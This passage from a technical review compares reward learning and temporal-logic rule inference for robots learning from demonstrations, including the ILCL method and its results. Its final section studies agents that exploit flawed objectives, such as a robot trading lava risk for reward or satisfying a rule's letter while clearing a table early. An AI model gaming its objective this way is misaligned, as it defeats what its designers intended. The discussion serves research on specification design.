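The third and fourth methods lost much less than the first when the training worlds were evenly varied. A reward learned in a single world transferred worse than copying the expert's actions. The version in the last row, which omits the initial round of visits, did slightly better than the full method. In a separate test with mazes, the learner often chose mazes whose goals were all out of reach. The expert wanders evenly in such a maze, which shows that the reachable tiles are all worth the same.

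These experiments cover only small worlds and rewards that are linear in known features, and the learner knew how randomly the expert acted. Villin and colleagues also prove that the learner can't correct errors that none of the available worlds would reveal. Formula learners have the same limit, as in the example of the centrepiece that was always out of reach.

### Trade-offs of degree

Many tasks can be done more or less well, and rewards express this directly. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), give the example of driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to weigh speed, distance and other aims. They assume that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm may never find the expert's weights, but its policy performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, because a policy that matches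 the expert's average features gets the same score whatever the weights are. The guarantee applies only to the environment of the demonstrations, so it doesn't rule out failures like the one with the missing charging tile.

Some rewards can also be learned without a list of features or propositions. IRL researchers have used neural networks to compute rewards from raw sensor data, and developers of large language models train neural reward models on people's comparisons of texts. Nobody has a list of propositions that captures what makes one answer more helpful than another.

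Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues accept that a yes-or-no specification can't encode "run as fast as possible", but argue that such aims can often be recast as yes-or-no tasks. If a runner has some chance of entering a losing state at every step, the task "win the race" is enough to make it run as fast as it can. With a 1% chance per step, a 10-step run wins with probability 0.904 and a 12-step run with probability 0.886.

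The reply works in this case, but it depends on the model of the world giving some chance of losing at every step. A 1% chance has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe discounting in this way. The preference for speed therefore comes from the model instead of the reward. If the model contains no such risk, all runs that finish are equally good.

The recast task can also change what the runner does. Suppose that running raises the chance of losing to 2% per step, perhaps because of falls. The probability of winning in 10 steps drops to 0.817, so the runner should walk and take 12 steps, which may be sensible but isn't "as fast as possible".

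The same device weakens prohibitions. Suppose the robot must recharge without touching lava, and has a 1% chance of failing at each step. A 4-step path beside the lava, with a 5% chance overall of slipping in, succeeds with probability 0.91. A safe 12-step detour succeeds with probability 0.89. A planner that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula takes the path beside the lava, because falling in and arriving too late violate the formula equally. Weighted STL avoids this problem by keeping the rule fixed and learning weights for its margins, but only for trade-offs between quantities that appear in the rule.

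### Demonstrators who make mistakes

IRL usually models people as approximately optimal, which allows for some bad choices. A single step into lava lowers the inferred penalty for lava, and the resulting policy becomes slightly more likely to enter it. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold for an imperfect expert, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

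How well formula inference tolerates mistakes in the demonstrations depends on the learner. A version-space learner eliminates the correct formula after one bad demonstration, while a learner that uses an entropy likelihood can keep a strict rule that one run in five violates. If the learner keeps the formula, the robot still applies the prohibition in full. If there are too many mistakes, the learner may drop the prohibition altogether. Neither kind of learner can correct a mistake that appears in every demonstration.

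Even a failed demonstration can be informative. In an example by Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, wind pushes an agent off course and it never reaches a yellow tile, but its actions still suggest that it was trying to get there and avoid red tiles. Reward learners and formula learners can both infer this if they model how the demonstrator chooses actions.

### A reward for the task and a formula for the rules

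*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) combines the two approaches. A person supplies the task reward, and the program learns a formula that restricts how the robot may earn it. The formula is in a version of LTL for finite runs, and the program also learns its numerical thresholds.

1. A genetic search looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the runs of earlier policies violate as often as possible.
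2. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to collect as much task reward as it can while satisfying the formula.
3. After several rounds, the program returns the formula whose policy comes closest to the demonstrators' actions.

The robot's own runs take the place of rejected examples. The idea resembles the cost-based method of Chou and colleagues. If the robot can get more reward than the demonstrators by doing something they never did, there may be a rule against it. But some of these runs may be acceptable, in which case the search will favour a formula that is too strict. The search also gives a score of zero to any formula that a single demonstration violates, so one mistaken demonstration rules out the correct rule.

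Cho and colleagues compared this method with three methods that learn numerical constraints and two IRL methods that divide a task into stages. They simulated two kinds of navigation, wiping a surface, and pushing a peg into a shallow hole. In navigation, for example, the robot always had to avoid red regions, and had to avoid blue ones until it reached a green one.

Their method broke the true rules least often, both in the training worlds and in new ones. In the new worlds, every other method broke them in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one IRL method on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. The learned formulas were close to the true ones. Runs that satisfied the learned formula broke the true rule 1.3% of the time in the navigation example above and 18.5% of the time when the robot had to visit three regions in order. Some of these failures may come from slightly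 loose thresholds, such as 0.061 instead of the true 0.06.

Even so, the method violated the rule in 63.3% of runs on the peg task in new worlds, though usually by small margins. This is partly because training turns the formula into a penalty with an adjustable weight, so the robot can still give up some compliance for reward.

The setup of the comparison with IRL also favoured the new method. The true rules were temporal formulas, and the method received the correct task reward, while the IRL methods had to infer the task and the rules together, though Cho and colleagues gave them extra features to help. The results are good evidence that temporal rules are hard to recover as numerical rewards, but they don't show which approach would do better on a task where success is mostly a matter of degree.

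Other hybrids divide the work differently. For example, Watanabe and colleagues write the safety rules by hand and learn the task and the demonstrator's preferences.

### Agents that exploit a flawed objective

An agent that plans well will find behaviour that scores well under its objective, whether or not anyone wanted that behaviour. With a reward, a large enough gain in one place can outweigh harm in another, as in the lava example. Shah and colleagues cite the difficulty of extracting a specification from a learned reward as a drawback of IRL. The same difficulty makes harmful trade-offs hard to find in advance, because the best behaviour depends on the discount factor and the environment as well as the reward weights.

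A formula doesn't allow this kind of exchange between its clauses. It also stops rewarding effort once a run satisfies it. The automatic checks described earlier can find some flaws in a formula before anyone trains an agent.

But the agent can still exploit whatever the formula leaves out. The rule G¬t ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p) protects the centrepiece only from the robot's arm, so it allows the robot to knock the centrepiece over with the plate it is carrying. The trace ∅, {p}, {p, b}, ∅ also satisfies the rule, although the robot has cleared the table again by the end. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that no approach to machine ethics had yet addressed how to capture it.

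Adding a reward to a formula gives the agent an incentive to exploit these gaps. If tidiness earns a reward, clearing the table early becomes the best plan. Cho and colleagues mention a similar problem, in which a robot could linger in states with a high reward and satisfy the formula only at the last step. They avoid it by giving high rewards only in states where the formula is already satisfied. This solution requires a person to foresee the problem.

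Their training loop also offers some protection. When a policy exploits a gap in the current formula, the next search looks for a formula that excludes the policy's runs. If, during training, the robot cleared the table early and no demonstrator did, the search could add a clause about how the run must end. This works only for gaps that the robot finds in the training worlds and that the available propositions can describe.
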